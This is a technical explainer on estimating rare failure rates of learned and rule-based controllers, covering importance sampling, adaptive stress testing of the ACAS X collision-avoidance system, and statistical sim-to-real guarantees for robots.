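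Training on difficult conditions can make a controller worse in ordinary ones. He and colleagues illustrate this with a small classification problem that has ten exceptional regions. One network trained on many examples from a single exceptional region and on varied ordinary examples. A second trained on all ten exceptional regions but on little variety among the ordinary examples. On the nine exceptional regions missing from the first network's training data, the first network was right 45.4% of the time and the second 77.2%. On ordinary examples, the first was right 92.4% of the time and the second 70.8%.

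For this reason, the researchers keep the original controller and switch to the specially trained one only when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. On the walking and robot-arm tasks that used reinforcement learning or physical arms, the combined systems reduced failure rates by 59 to 67%. For the arm under simulated pushes, the best threshold was zero, so the specially trained controller was used throughout.

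A team that retrains a controller on the failures it has found needs to estimate the failure probability again, because the old estimate applies only to the old controller. The old predictor may also flag problems that retraining has removed. Rerunning the same difficult starts would show whether those failures are gone, but not whether new ones have appeared elsewhere.

### Fifty episodes per task

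Many published evaluations are still far too short to find rare failures. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training a simulated human body driven by 416 muscles. It has 22 tasks, including standing, running, climbing stairs and catching a cube, and by default it evaluates each task over 50 episodes.

Even if all 50 succeed, the failure probability could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The chance of seeing at least one failure depends on the true rate:

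| True failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure in 50 episodes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 92% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 110,000 | 0.045% |

A team would have to repeat the 50-episode evaluation about 2,200 times to expect one fall from a controller like DeepMind's median humanoid.

This is a reasonable choice for the benchmark's purpose, because most of its controllers fail often. The best of the four main training methods succeeded in 52% of episodes on average, and two of the others in 13% and 3%. Fifty episodes are enough to reveal differences that large but are less suited to small ones. For example, Ou and colleagues tested one controller three times on the catching task without added disturbances, once at the start of each of three series of tests, and it scored 80, 62 and 78%.

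The benchmark also contains an example of a failure that importance sampling could not have found. A controller trained with the algorithm SAC stood upright in all 50 episodes of the standard evaluation. Ou and colleagues then added disturbances of three kinds:

| Disturbance while standing | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Noise on the muscle commands, standard deviation 0.05 to 0.15 | 100% |
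| Noise on the muscle commands, standard deviation 0.20 | 96% |
| Each muscle up to 20% stronger or weaker | 100% |
| Noise on the sensor readings, standard deviation 0.02 | 0% |

The smallest amount of sensor noise tested made the controller fail every time. It also cut the success rates of the SAC controllers for sitting down and for lifting a weight overhead from 84% and 96% to zero.

Uesato and colleagues kept their search within the distribution on which the controllers had trained. Their method changes how often the tester draws each condition, but it can't produce a condition that the original distribution excludes. Such a condition has a p of zero and therefore a weight of zero, so a failure there would add nothing to the estimate. Ou and colleagues had to add the sensor noise to expose the SAC controller's weakness, and then 50 episodes were more than enough. It therefore makes sense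 to run short tests with wider ranges and additional disturbances first, and to run the long search for rare failures only on a distribution that includes the disturbances the machine will meet.

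## Aircraft collision avoidance: failures that need a sequence of disturbances

Uesato and colleagues searched over conditions that a simulator samples once, at the start of a run, such as the humanoid's pose. Disturbances can also arrive throughout a run, and whether the controller fails can depend on their order and timing.

Suppose two aircraft have systems that warn of collisions and tell the pilots to climb or descend. One aircraft is slightly above the other when its system tells the pilot to climb. The pilot takes about five seconds to react, and in that time the aircraft sinks below the other one, so the pilot then climbs towards it instead of away from it. If the aircraft had sunk ten seconds earlier, the system would probably have told the pilot to descend, and if it had sunk ten seconds later, the pilot would already have been climbing.

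Random testing seldom produces such a sequence, because many separate draws have to turn out a particular way one after another.

### Ten strong gusts in a row

Suppose that a controller fails only after ten consecutive gusts from the worst 10%. If the simulator draws each gust independently, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Real wind tends to stay strong for a while. If a strong gust follows another strong gust 80% of the time, the probability is

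0.1 × 0.8^9 = 1.3%,

which is about 134 million times as high.

| Chance that another strong gust follows a strong one | Probability that ten given gusts are all strong |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent draws) | 1 in 10,000,000,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,120 |
| 80% | 1 in 75 |
| 90% | 1 in 26 |

Strong gusts can make up 10% of all gusts in all four models, so a histogram of single gusts would look the same for each. To choose between the models, engineers need wind recordings in their original order. InnoCube's gyroscope model includes both extremes of correlation over time, a constant bias with complete correlation and white noise with none.

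Drawing the wind independently at each time step also makes the result depend on the length of the step. If each draw has a 0.1 probability of strong wind, the probability of ten seconds of strong wind is 10^−10 with one draw per second but 10^−100 with ten draws per second. Engineers can avoid this by specifying a gust's duration in seconds instead of steps.

### A collision avoidance system under test

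In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for harmful sequences of disturbances in simulations of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS.

The developers of ACAS X produced its logic by dynamic programming. They wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move during an encounter and assigned penalties to collisions and alerts. A computer then worked backwards from the end of the encounter to find the instruction with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. Reinforcement learning can solve the same kind of problem by trial and error, but here testers use it in a search program that learns which disturbances make ACAS X fail.

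The researchers received prototypes as compiled programs, which they could run step by step without seeing their internal state. They simulated each encounter for up to 50 one-second steps. They drew the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar data. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones.

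The disturbances were pilot manoeuvres that changed airspeed, vertical speed and turn rate. Once a pilot responded to an instruction, the tester could no longer influence the vertical part of that pilot's manoeuvres. The failure in this study was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

### Rewarding the tester for likely failures

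Almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely path to failure. If x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t the state of the simulation, the tester tries to maximise

p(x_0 | s_0) · p(x_1 | s_1) · … · p(x_T | s_T),

on condition that the run ends in failure. Each factor is the probability density of a disturbance under the assumed model.

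The tester earns rewards as follows:

- log p(x_t | s_t) at each step, so that unlikely disturbances cost more
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- minus the closest distance between the aircraft if it ends without one

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the product above. The tester can use the distance to see which runs without a failure came close to one. If the bonus is large enough, any run with a failure scores higher than any run without one, and a likely failure scores higher than an unlikely one.

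For Gaussian disturbances, a push of z standard deviations lowers the reward by z²/2 compared with no push. Ten pushes of one standard deviation in the same direction lower the reward by 5 in total, as does a single push of 3.2 standard deviations, but the ten add up to about three times as much push. The reward therefore favors many moderate disturbances in the same direction, which independent random draws rarely produce.

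The formula treats disturbances as independent once the state is known, but it can still represent lasting gusts if the state includes the current wind speed, because the next gust can then depend on it. If wind speed is left out, the calculated probability of a long gust will be far too low.

The tester could not access ACAS X's internal state, so it could not save a situation and restore it later. Lee and colleagues instead had the tester choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the tester can return to any moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

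The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences. Each run follows a promising branch from earlier runs, adds a new step, and finishes with random seeds. The number of seeds the search can try at a point in the tree grows with the number of visits N as 0.5 × N^0.85, so 2,000 runs allow about 320 different first steps. This limit makes the search explore promising first steps further instead of starting afresh on every run.

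### The near-collisions

The researchers first tested ACAS X by itself, with all aircraft carrying the same prototype. They ran a separate search from each starting encounter.

| Aircraft | Starting encounters | Simulated runs for each | Encounters with a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |

They also compared tree search with plain random sampling on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time limit increased, while random sampling found none at any time limit they tried.

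Most of the failures had several causes. The example at the start of this section is based on one of the near-collisions, in which the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, and a reversal of the instructions then came too late. In other cases, an aircraft turned sharply while another descended fast, or a pilot manoeuvred against an instruction before obeying it.

The systems coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each can receive conflicting messages from the other two. In one failure, this led to all three receiving the same target climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness in the logic and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

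Other failures depended more on the simulator's assumptions about pilots. In some encounters, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Real systems warn pilots about nearby traffic well before the first instruction, which makes such a manoeuvre less likely, but the simulator left out the effect of these warnings. Lee and colleagues therefore consider these cases even rarer than their model implied. ACAS X could intervene earlier to prevent them, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts.

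### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

A failure of a new system is more worrying if the old one would have prevented it. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues simulated the two systems side by side with the same seeds. In this differential test, the tester received the bonus if the first system failed and lost the same amount if the second did. The rewards for distance and likely disturbances worked similarly. The researchers ran the test in both directions and kept the ten best runs for each starting encounter.

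| | Only ACAS X fails | Only TCAS fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting encounters | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Search iterations for each | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Near-collisions among the 27,000 runs kept | 28 | 39 |
| Starting encounters that led to them | 10 | 22 |

In one case where only ACAS X failed, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then issued stronger instructions in the original directions, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS, which issued no instructions, the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X alerts later to reduce unnecessary warnings, but other cases showed that this leaves less time to respond when aircraft climb or descend quickly.

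In one of the opposite cases, TCAS issued its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude. The pilots responded late, so following these instructions and the later reversal made the aircraft cross twice more, and they nearly collided at the third crossing. ACAS X avoided this by alerting slightly earlier.

The researchers found it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more near-collisions, which agreed with earlier random simulations. The number of starting encounters is better evidence than the number of runs, because several of the ten runs kept for each encounter can be variants of the same failure. If both searches were equally likely to succeed, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20. The comparison is also not perfectly matched, because the same seed can produce different pilot manoeuvres once the two systems give different instructions.

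### A ranked list without a failure rate

As with the guided search for the humanoid's falls, the 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters are not a failure rate. Random simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which Lee and colleagues cite, did estimate rates:

| Set of random encounters | Number of encounters | Near-collisions with TCAS | Near-collisions with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% |
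| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% |

ACAS X did better in every set of encounters, but its rate varied more than a hundredfold between sets. Each rate therefore applies to a particular set, not to air traffic in general.

The tester ranks failures by probability density, not probability, so the ranking is reliable only for runs of the same length. The altitude-crossing failure lasted 36 seconds and has a density of 5.3 × 10^−18. A failure with a sharp turn and a fast descent has a density about 12 times as high, 6.5 × 10^−17, but it lasted 48 seconds, so its density is the product of more factors. If the model draws one vertical speed per second, stating that speed in inches instead of feet would divide the density by 12 at every step. The longer run would be divided more times and would then rank below the shorter one.

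Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that the most likely failure gives a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. The bound applies to each failure path separately, but not to their combined probability. If the most likely path has a probability of one in 100 million, a million other paths with a probability of one in a billion each still add up to one in 1,000. Koren and colleagues also warn that adaptive stress testing needs accurate models of every participant in the scenario and can settle on a failure that is only locally the most likely.

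The method cannot prove that no failure exists. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no near-collision, it may have missed one, or the starting positions may have made one impossible. Dietrich and colleagues note that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

### Weights that multiply over a run

Importance sampling can estimate the failure probability here too. Because the tester now draws a disturbance from the proposal q at every step, a run's weight is a product:

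W = [p(x_0 | s_0)/q(x_0 | s_0)] · [p(x_1 | s_1)/q(x_1 | s_1)] · … · [p(x_T | s_T)/q(x_T | s_T)].

Small differences between the factors grow quickly. If the factors of two failed runs differ by 10% at every step, one run counts 6.7 times as much as the other after 20 steps and almost 14,000 times as much after 100. The estimate then depends on a few runs, and repeating the test can give a very different answer.

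A good proposal keeps the weights of failed runs close together. Let v(s) be the chance of failure from state s, and let s′ be the state that follows disturbance x. If the disturbance fully determines the next state, the best proposal is

q(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′)/v(s).

A disturbance that makes failure 100 times as likely should therefore be drawn 100 times as often. The weight at each step becomes v(s)/v(s′). When the weights are multiplied, every intermediate v cancels, and since v equals 1 at failure, the product is v(s_0), the failure probability at the start. Every run would end in failure and have this weight, so a single run would give the correct failure probability. The tester doesn't know v in advance, however, and has to learn an approximation during the simulations.

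### Accelerated policy evaluation

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that updates an estimate of v after each step and uses it to adjust the proposal. The first test used a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which had to cross a small grid without entering moving lava. The controller failed in about four of every 1,000 episodes. The method settled on this figure after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for random testing.

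For continuous problems, the method represents v with a Gaussian process and the proposal with a neural network. In the hardest of these tests, a car following a fixed rule turned left across a junction at constant speed while the tester controlled another car. The true crash probability was 1.70 in a million per episode, so random testing would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of at least one crash. The learned tester ran for about 1,000 episodes, and by the end it was producing crashes in 75% of episodes. It accelerated the other car early in the episode and then let it drive normally, so the timing of the disturbances mattered here too.

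The researchers repeated each method five times:

| Method | Mean estimate, per million | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous version of their method | 2.78 | 2.88 |
| Same method with states and actions divided into cells | 2,449 | 149 |
| Cross-entropy method with the same division | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random testing | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The continuous version's estimates averaged to the right order of magnitude, but a single estimate could be far off. For example, four estimates near 1.3 and one near 8.5 would give the published mean and standard deviation. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits its proposal to the failures found so far, produced many crashes but estimated a probability close to zero every time. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

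At the original crash rate, the learned tester would have had almost no crashes to learn from, so the researchers began with a wider distribution of the other car's actions. The learned tester lost its advantage over random testing on a simulated lunar lander that failed 1.3 times in 1,000. Both methods' estimates of the failure rate were about right on average, but the standard deviation was 0.42 per 1,000 for random testing and 1.28 for the learned tester.

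### One proposal for each way to fall

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how a proposal can miss half of the failures. They tested a rule-based controller that balances a pendulum for 20 steps of 0.05 seconds while a random torque disturbs it at every step. With Gaussian torques, the pendulum fell about twice in 100,000 runs, either to the left or to the right.

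The researchers used neural networks to set the proposal according to the pendulum's current state. One version learned directly from complete runs, as policy-gradient reinforcement learning does. The other learned the chance of failure after each action. They compared both with a cross-entropy method that ignores the state. Each test used 50,000 runs, in which random sampling would produce about one fall on average. The table gives the average error over ten tests, as a percentage of the true failure probability.

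| Method | One proposal | Two proposals | Four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 103% | – | – |
| Cross-entropy, same proposal in every state | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| Learning from complete runs | 51% | 10% | 14% |
| Learning the chance of failure | 56% | 30% | 34% |

A single Gaussian proposal tended to push the pendulum in only one direction, so the estimates from complete runs were about half the true value. They varied so little between tests that the error would have been easy to overlook. When there were two proposals, one specialised in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right.

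The 10% error is about as small as this experiment could measure. Corso and colleagues estimated the true value from five million random runs, which contained only about 98 falls, so the estimate is uncertain by about 10%.

Mixing proposals also stabilises the weights. With M proposals, the researchers divide the run's original density by the average of its densities under all of them:

W = p(run) / [(q_1(run) + … + q_M(run))/M].

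Suppose a fall to the left is 100 times as likely under the left-hand proposal as under the original distribution, but only a thousandth as likely under the right-hand one. If the right-hand proposal produces such a fall, its weight under that proposal alone would be 1,000, and this one run could dominate the estimate. Its weight under the average of the two proposals is about 0.02. A run receives a large weight only if every proposal makes it much less likely than the original distribution does.

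One of the proposals can be the original distribution, as in Dietrich and colleagues' defensive sampling. The limit on the weights then stays the same however long the run is, provided that the tester chooses one proposal for the whole run. If the tester instead flips a coin to choose the proposal at every step, the limit doubles with each step and exceeds a million after 20 steps. Defensive sampling protects against extreme weights but does not find failures. It did not help Corso and colleagues, probably because the original distribution hardly ever made the pendulum fall.

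Early trials of both learned methods failed when the disturbance at each step had many variables. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) fit the proposal to a relaxed form of the ideal distribution. They report that their method gave more accurate estimates than random sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods did on four systems with sequential disturbances.

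### A walking robot and a ship

Both kinds of search also work on learned controllers. Koren and colleagues set up a stress test for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to balance a cart-pole. The tester chooses the force on the cart at each step.

In 2026, He and colleagues used sequential weights to evaluate their learned controllers for a four-legged robot. At each step, the tester could place a bump up to 10 cm high or a hollow up to 10 cm deep in the robot's path, no more than 80 cm ahead. They estimated a failure rate of one in 2,800 for the original controller and one in 6,800 for the combined system, using about 120,000 weighted runs for each. To limit the product of the weights, the sampling rule returns to uniform draws when the product leaves the permitted range.

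The researchers also compared the two versions on 119,920 matched runs. The combined system succeeded in 681 runs where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. These new failures are a reason to look beyond the lower average. The counts come from deliberately difficult terrain, so they are not failure rates.

The published rates apply to ground on which every patch is equally likely at every step. On real rough ground, difficult patches cluster, so several in a row may be much more common than under this assumption, as with gusts. Weighting cannot correct this because it only restores the assumed distribution.

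Uneven weights also matter when there is only one draw per run. In a test by He and colleagues, a physical robot arm ran 50 trials with weighted starting positions. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², was only about 12. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2 to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3 to 6.6%). The intervals do not include uncertainty in the learned risk score or in the choice of threshold for switching controllers.

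Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, stress-tested collision avoidance at sea. Their tester chooses waypoints for several other ships and is rewarded for creating collision risks without abrupt course changes. The simulator combines separate models, and the internal state of some may be hidden, so the tester uses a neural network with a memory of earlier observations and actions. They report that the trained tester also works in new traffic situations and on another version of the collision avoidance system. Reusing the tester makes it quicker to test a new version, but a tester trained on the old version may miss weaknesses that only the new one has.

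## A simulated robot hand: statistical guarantees and the distribution they assume

Failure rates estimated from weighted runs and statistical guarantees from ordinary random runs both apply only to the distribution that the tester assumes. Vincent and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2024) derive such guarantees for several measures of performance and calculate how the guarantees weaken when the simulator is wrong. In their main experiment, a simulated Shadow Hand (a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom) has to turn over an egg of uncertain weight and friction.

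### Two assumptions

Vincent and colleagues reduce each rollout to one number, its cost. This could be the distance by which a lander misses its target, or simply 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The simulator then acts as an elaborate random-number generator, and the same statistics apply however complicated the robot is. The guarantees rest on two assumptions:

- The rollouts are independent and come from the same distribution.
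- The simulator reproduces the randomness of real operation exactly, and also represents the engineers' uncertainty about starting states and physical parameters.

The researchers acknowledge that neither assumption will hold exactly in practice. The first is easy to approximate in a simulator, but the second is much harder.

The second assumption also combines two kinds of uncertainty. Wind changes from one flight to the next, but a particular egg has one weight, even if nobody knows it. If a controller fails only with the heaviest 5% of eggs, its failure probability over all eggs is 5%, but a robot that always handles the same egg from that 5% will fail every time.

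### Bounds on typical and bad runs

The value-at-risk is a chosen quantile of the cost, such as the 95th percentile. Suppose that a tester runs 59 independent rollouts. Each cost has at most a 95% chance of lying below the 95th percentile. The largest cost lies below it only if all 59 do, which has a probability of at most

0.95^59 = 4.8%.

The largest cost is therefore an upper limit on the 95th percentile, with about 95% confidence. If the costs are landing errors and the largest is 4.2 m, the tester can be about 95% confident that at least 95% of simulated landings miss by no more than 4.2 m.

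With more rollouts, the tester can use a less extreme cost. The second-largest is enough after 93 rollouts, and the 39th-largest after 1,000. In general, the limit at confidence 1 − δ is the k-th smallest of n costs, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

P(Y < k) ≥ 1 − δ,

and Y follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability τ (0.95 for the 95th percentile).

Bounds on the expected cost need an extra assumption, because an extremely high cost can raise the mean even if it is too rare to appear in the sample. The tester has to specify the worst possible cost. The bound then averages the observed costs after moving a share

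ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

of the weight from the lowest costs to that worst cost. At 95% confidence, ε is 1.2% after 10,000 rollouts. Hill's penalty for a runaway pendulum shows how much this can matter. If its 10 million is the worst possible cost, it adds about 122,000 to the bound after 10,000 rollouts, although the learned controller's average penalty was only 212.

The conditional value-at-risk, the mean cost of the worst runs, is even harder to bound. For the worst 5% of runs, the tester needs at least 600 rollouts at 95% confidence, about ten times as many as for the 95th percentile. The assumed worst cost still has 77% of the weight in the bound after 1,000 rollouts and 24% after 10,000. Vincent and colleagues limit this effect by clipping the costs, but the bound then applies only to the clipped costs. They use the one-sided binomial limit for the failure probability.

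They checked all four bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots, using 80% confidence and 100 rollouts per bound. They calculated each bound 1,000 times and compared it with a reference value from 10,000 rollouts. All four held at least 80% of the time. The bounds on the 70th percentile and the failure probability were fairly tight, while those on the two means were looser.

In another test, a four-legged robot had to keep its body within a set height range in at least 70% of rollouts. With ten rollouts and 80% confidence, the rule accepts a controller that fails at most once. A controller just short of the 70% requirement passes about 15% of the time, which is within the 20% that 80% confidence allows. But about one time in four, the rule rejects a controller that succeeds in 90% of rollouts. More rollouts would make such rejections rarer.

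These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they cannot test whether a simulator matches reality, because the reference values came from the same simulator as the bounds.

### Choosing the best of 20 plans

Vincent and colleagues generated 20 plans for a simulated robot hand to turn over an egg with a density of 1,000 kg/m³ and a sliding friction coefficient of 1. Each plan is a fixed sequence of commands over 100 time steps rather than a learned controller, but the same statistical methods apply to both. They ran each plan 30 times, drawing the density uniformly between 700 and 1,200 kg/m³ and the sliding friction coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2, and also varying two other friction coefficients. They scored each run by how far the egg was from its target position and orientation.

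For each plan, they calculated an upper limit on the 70th percentile of the cost and chose the plan with the lowest limit. That limit is likely to be too low, because a plan can rank first through luck in its rollouts.

The size of the error is easiest to see with failures. Suppose that 20 controllers all fail 5% of the time, and a tester runs each one 59 times. For a single controller, a clean record would support a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Each controller has a 4.8% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has one is

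1 − (1 − 0.048)^20 ≈ 63%.

A tester who picks a controller that had no failures in testing and reports the usual limit would therefore make a false claim 63% of the time instead of 5%.

To correct for the choice among m controllers, the tester lowers the permitted error of each limit from δ to

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m).

With 20 controllers and an overall error of 5%, the error allowed for each controller is 0.26%, and each needs 117 clean rollouts instead of 59. This number grows slowly, reaching 193 for 1,000 controllers. If the tester reuses the same random conditions for every controller, the results are not independent, so Vincent and colleagues recommend the slightly stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall error by the number of controllers. For 20 controllers, it also requires 117 rollouts each. Alternatively, the tester can choose a controller from one set of rollouts and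 calculate its limit from a fresh set, which needs no correction.

In the hand experiment, the researchers accepted an overall error of 20%. The correction raised the confidence required for each plan from 80% to 98.9%, which moved the limit from the seventh-largest of the 30 costs to the fourth-largest. When they repeated the experiment 500 times, the corrected limit for the chosen plan held at least 80% of the time, but the uncorrected one did not.

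### When real costs differ from simulated costs

Vincent and colleagues measure the simulator's error by comparing the distributions of simulated and real costs. For each cost x, they take the share of simulated runs with a cost of x or less and subtract the corresponding share of real runs. The largest difference over all x is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If this distance is at most α, the chance of exceeding any given cost is at most α higher in reality than in simulation.

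This distance compares results, so it also covers errors in the simulated physics, such as a missing actuator delay. The density-ratio bound does not cover them because it compares only how often conditions occur.

The tester has to bound a higher percentile of the simulated costs to bound the real 95th percentile when the shift may be as large as α. The table shows how many rollouts this takes at 95% confidence, and what happens if the tester instead keeps the original limit, the largest of 59 costs.

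| Allowed shift α | Simulated percentile to bound | Fewest rollouts | Confidence if the tester keeps the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th | 59 | 95% |
| 1 point | 96th | 74 | 91% |
| 2 points | 97th | 99 | 83% |
| 4 points | 99th | 299 | 45% |
| 4.9 points | 99.9th | 2,995 | 6% |
| 5 points | 100th | no number is enough | 0% |

If the distribution shifts by 5 percentage points, 5% of real runs could have a cost that the simulator never produces, so no number of simulated runs can bound the 95th percentile of the real cost.

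For the failure probability, the limit simply rises by α. Suppose that a controller fails once in 1,000 simulated runs. The measured failure rate is 0.1% and the upper limit is 0.47%. If the real failure rate may be up to 2 percentage points higher than the simulated one, the limit becomes

0.47% + 2% = 2.47%.

A million runs with 1,000 failures would lower the limit only to about 2.1%, and almost all of that comes from the assumed shift. If the requirement is a failure rate below 1%, no amount of simulation can show that the controller meets it, even if the controller never fails in the simulator.

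Vincent and colleagues tested the analysis by changing how widely the starting states varied. For the four-legged robot, they calculated limits on the failure probability that allowed for shifts of 0, 5, 10 and 15 points. Each limit held with at least the stated confidence whenever the actual shift was within the allowance. For a simulated half-cheetah, the predicted confidence was sometimes too low. When the starting states varied less than assumed, the limit on the cost became more reliable, although the formula predicted that it would become less reliable. The "real" robots in both tests were also simulated, so the researchers could measure the shift directly.

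### The unknown size of the shift

An engineer with a physical robot usually does not know α, and Vincent and colleagues concede that choosing it may be difficult. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, also object that the guarantee is valid only if the assumed gap is large enough, but that a cautious choice makes the limit loose.

The shift also depends on the controller and the pass criterion, so engineers cannot measure it once for a simulator and reuse it. In the matched trials of the waste-collecting boat, the network trained without the rate limit failed 20 percentage points more often on the water than in simulation, but the properly trained network failed equally often in both. For the satellite InnoCube, a requirement to settle within 60 seconds would have given a shift of about 62 percentage points.

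Some researchers instead try to bound the error in the simulated motion. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit on this error for every state and command, with a stated confidence. Sampling the states more densely tightens the limit but takes more data. An engineer would still have to work out how these errors affect the failure rate.

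Real trials can provide an estimate of α, but for a reliable controller the simulation then adds little. Suppose that 60 matched trials all succeed, both in simulation and in reality. With 95% confidence, at most 4.9% of runs then fail only in reality. But the 60 real successes alone give the same limit for the overall real failure rate.

The robust bound is still useful if engineers use it to calculate how much distribution shift their requirement allows. If 1,000 runs without a failure give a limit of 0.3% and the requirement is 1%, the conclusion holds for a shift of up to 0.7 points. The engineers can then ask whether the simulator is likely to be that accurate, which is a more specific question than whether it is realistic.

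### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Matched trials are more helpful when results vary. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, calculate how much they can save. Their estimate is

average of (real result − β × simulated result) over n pairs + β × average of k further simulated results.

The factor β determines how much weight the simulation receives. With β set to 1, this is the correction used earlier for the boat. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

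1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)

times the variance from the real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Even unlimited simulation can therefore save at most a share ρ² of the real trials. That is 81% at a correlation of 0.9, 25% at 0.5 and nothing at zero. The simulator may be badly biased, as long as it predicts which real trials will go better than others.

By the formula, halving the number of real trials requires a correlation of at least about 0.71. Luo and colleagues report consistent reductions in variance in tests on driving and a four-legged robot. When the correlation is low, they train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene. This can raise the correlation, but it leaves fewer pairs for the estimate unless the training data come from elsewhere.

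For robot arms, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* reports saving over 25% of real trials for a controller with a correlation of 0.72, and over 20% for one with 0.59. The formula would allow up to 52% and 35%. Part of the difference comes from the paper's stronger guarantee that its intervals are valid for any number of trials. Luo and colleagues' intervals rely on an estimated variance, which can be too low when there are few pairs. When the robot-arm researchers tried that approach in simulation, its intervals sometimes missed the true mean more often as more simulated runs were added.

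Pairing can also be impractical, since someone has to recreate each real trial in the simulator. *X4Val* (2026) avoids this by learning to predict real results from unpaired simulated and real data. It reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in tests on driving and robot arms. Chen and Weng point out that its guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples.

### Using simulators to place bets

Chen and Weng use simulation in a way that cannot invalidate the result. Suppose that a tester wants to rule out a failure probability of 20%. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each real trial before it happens. After each trial, the wealth is multiplied by

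1 + λ(y − 0.2),

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is the stake. A negative stake is a bet on success. If the failure probability really is 20%, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the tester can therefore rule out 20% with 95% confidence. Repeating the calculation for every possible failure probability gives a confidence interval.

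The simulators only set the stakes. A simulator that predicts few failures bets heavily on success, and the method gives more influence to simulators whose predictions match the real trials. If the robot keeps succeeding, the stake determines how soon the tester can rule out 20%:

| Stake λ | Wealth multiplied by, after a success | After a failure | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 32 |
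| −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 17 |
| −1.25 (the limit) | 1.25 | 0 | 14 |

Bad simulators therefore increase the number of trials needed but do not make false conclusions more likely. The tester can also check the result after every trial and stop at any time. With the ordinary binomial limit, stopping as soon as the result looks good would invalidate the stated confidence.

The zero-failure formula also requires 14 successes, so even a perfect simulator saves no real trials if the controller never fails. The method is more useful for scores that vary, such as tracking errors.

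Chen and Weng tested it on synthetic data and on results from a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. On average, its intervals were 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. The reduction was 32% with 30 or fewer trials and 10% with 10 or fewer trials.

Only the humanoid tests used simulations of the robot itself. For the other two robots, the researchers set the stakes with banks of generic probability distributions, some with hundreds of members. Three simulations of the humanoid did about as well overall as these much larger banks and narrowed the interval faster at first. Much of the average gain therefore comes from how the method bets, and the results are weaker evidence about the value of an accurate physical simulation.

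### Replacing a controller already in service

If a safe controller is already operating, its records can provide real evidence about a new one. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, train a candidate in simulation and then estimate its real cost without running it. They take recorded runs of the current controller and weight each command by

probability that the candidate would choose it ÷ probability that the current controller would choose it.

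These weights multiply over a run, as in importance sampling of disturbance sequences. A betting test then gives an upper limit on the candidate's expected cost, and the candidate replaces the current controller only if this limit meets the requirement. A poor simulator tends to produce candidates that need more data or never pass, but it does not affect the guarantee.

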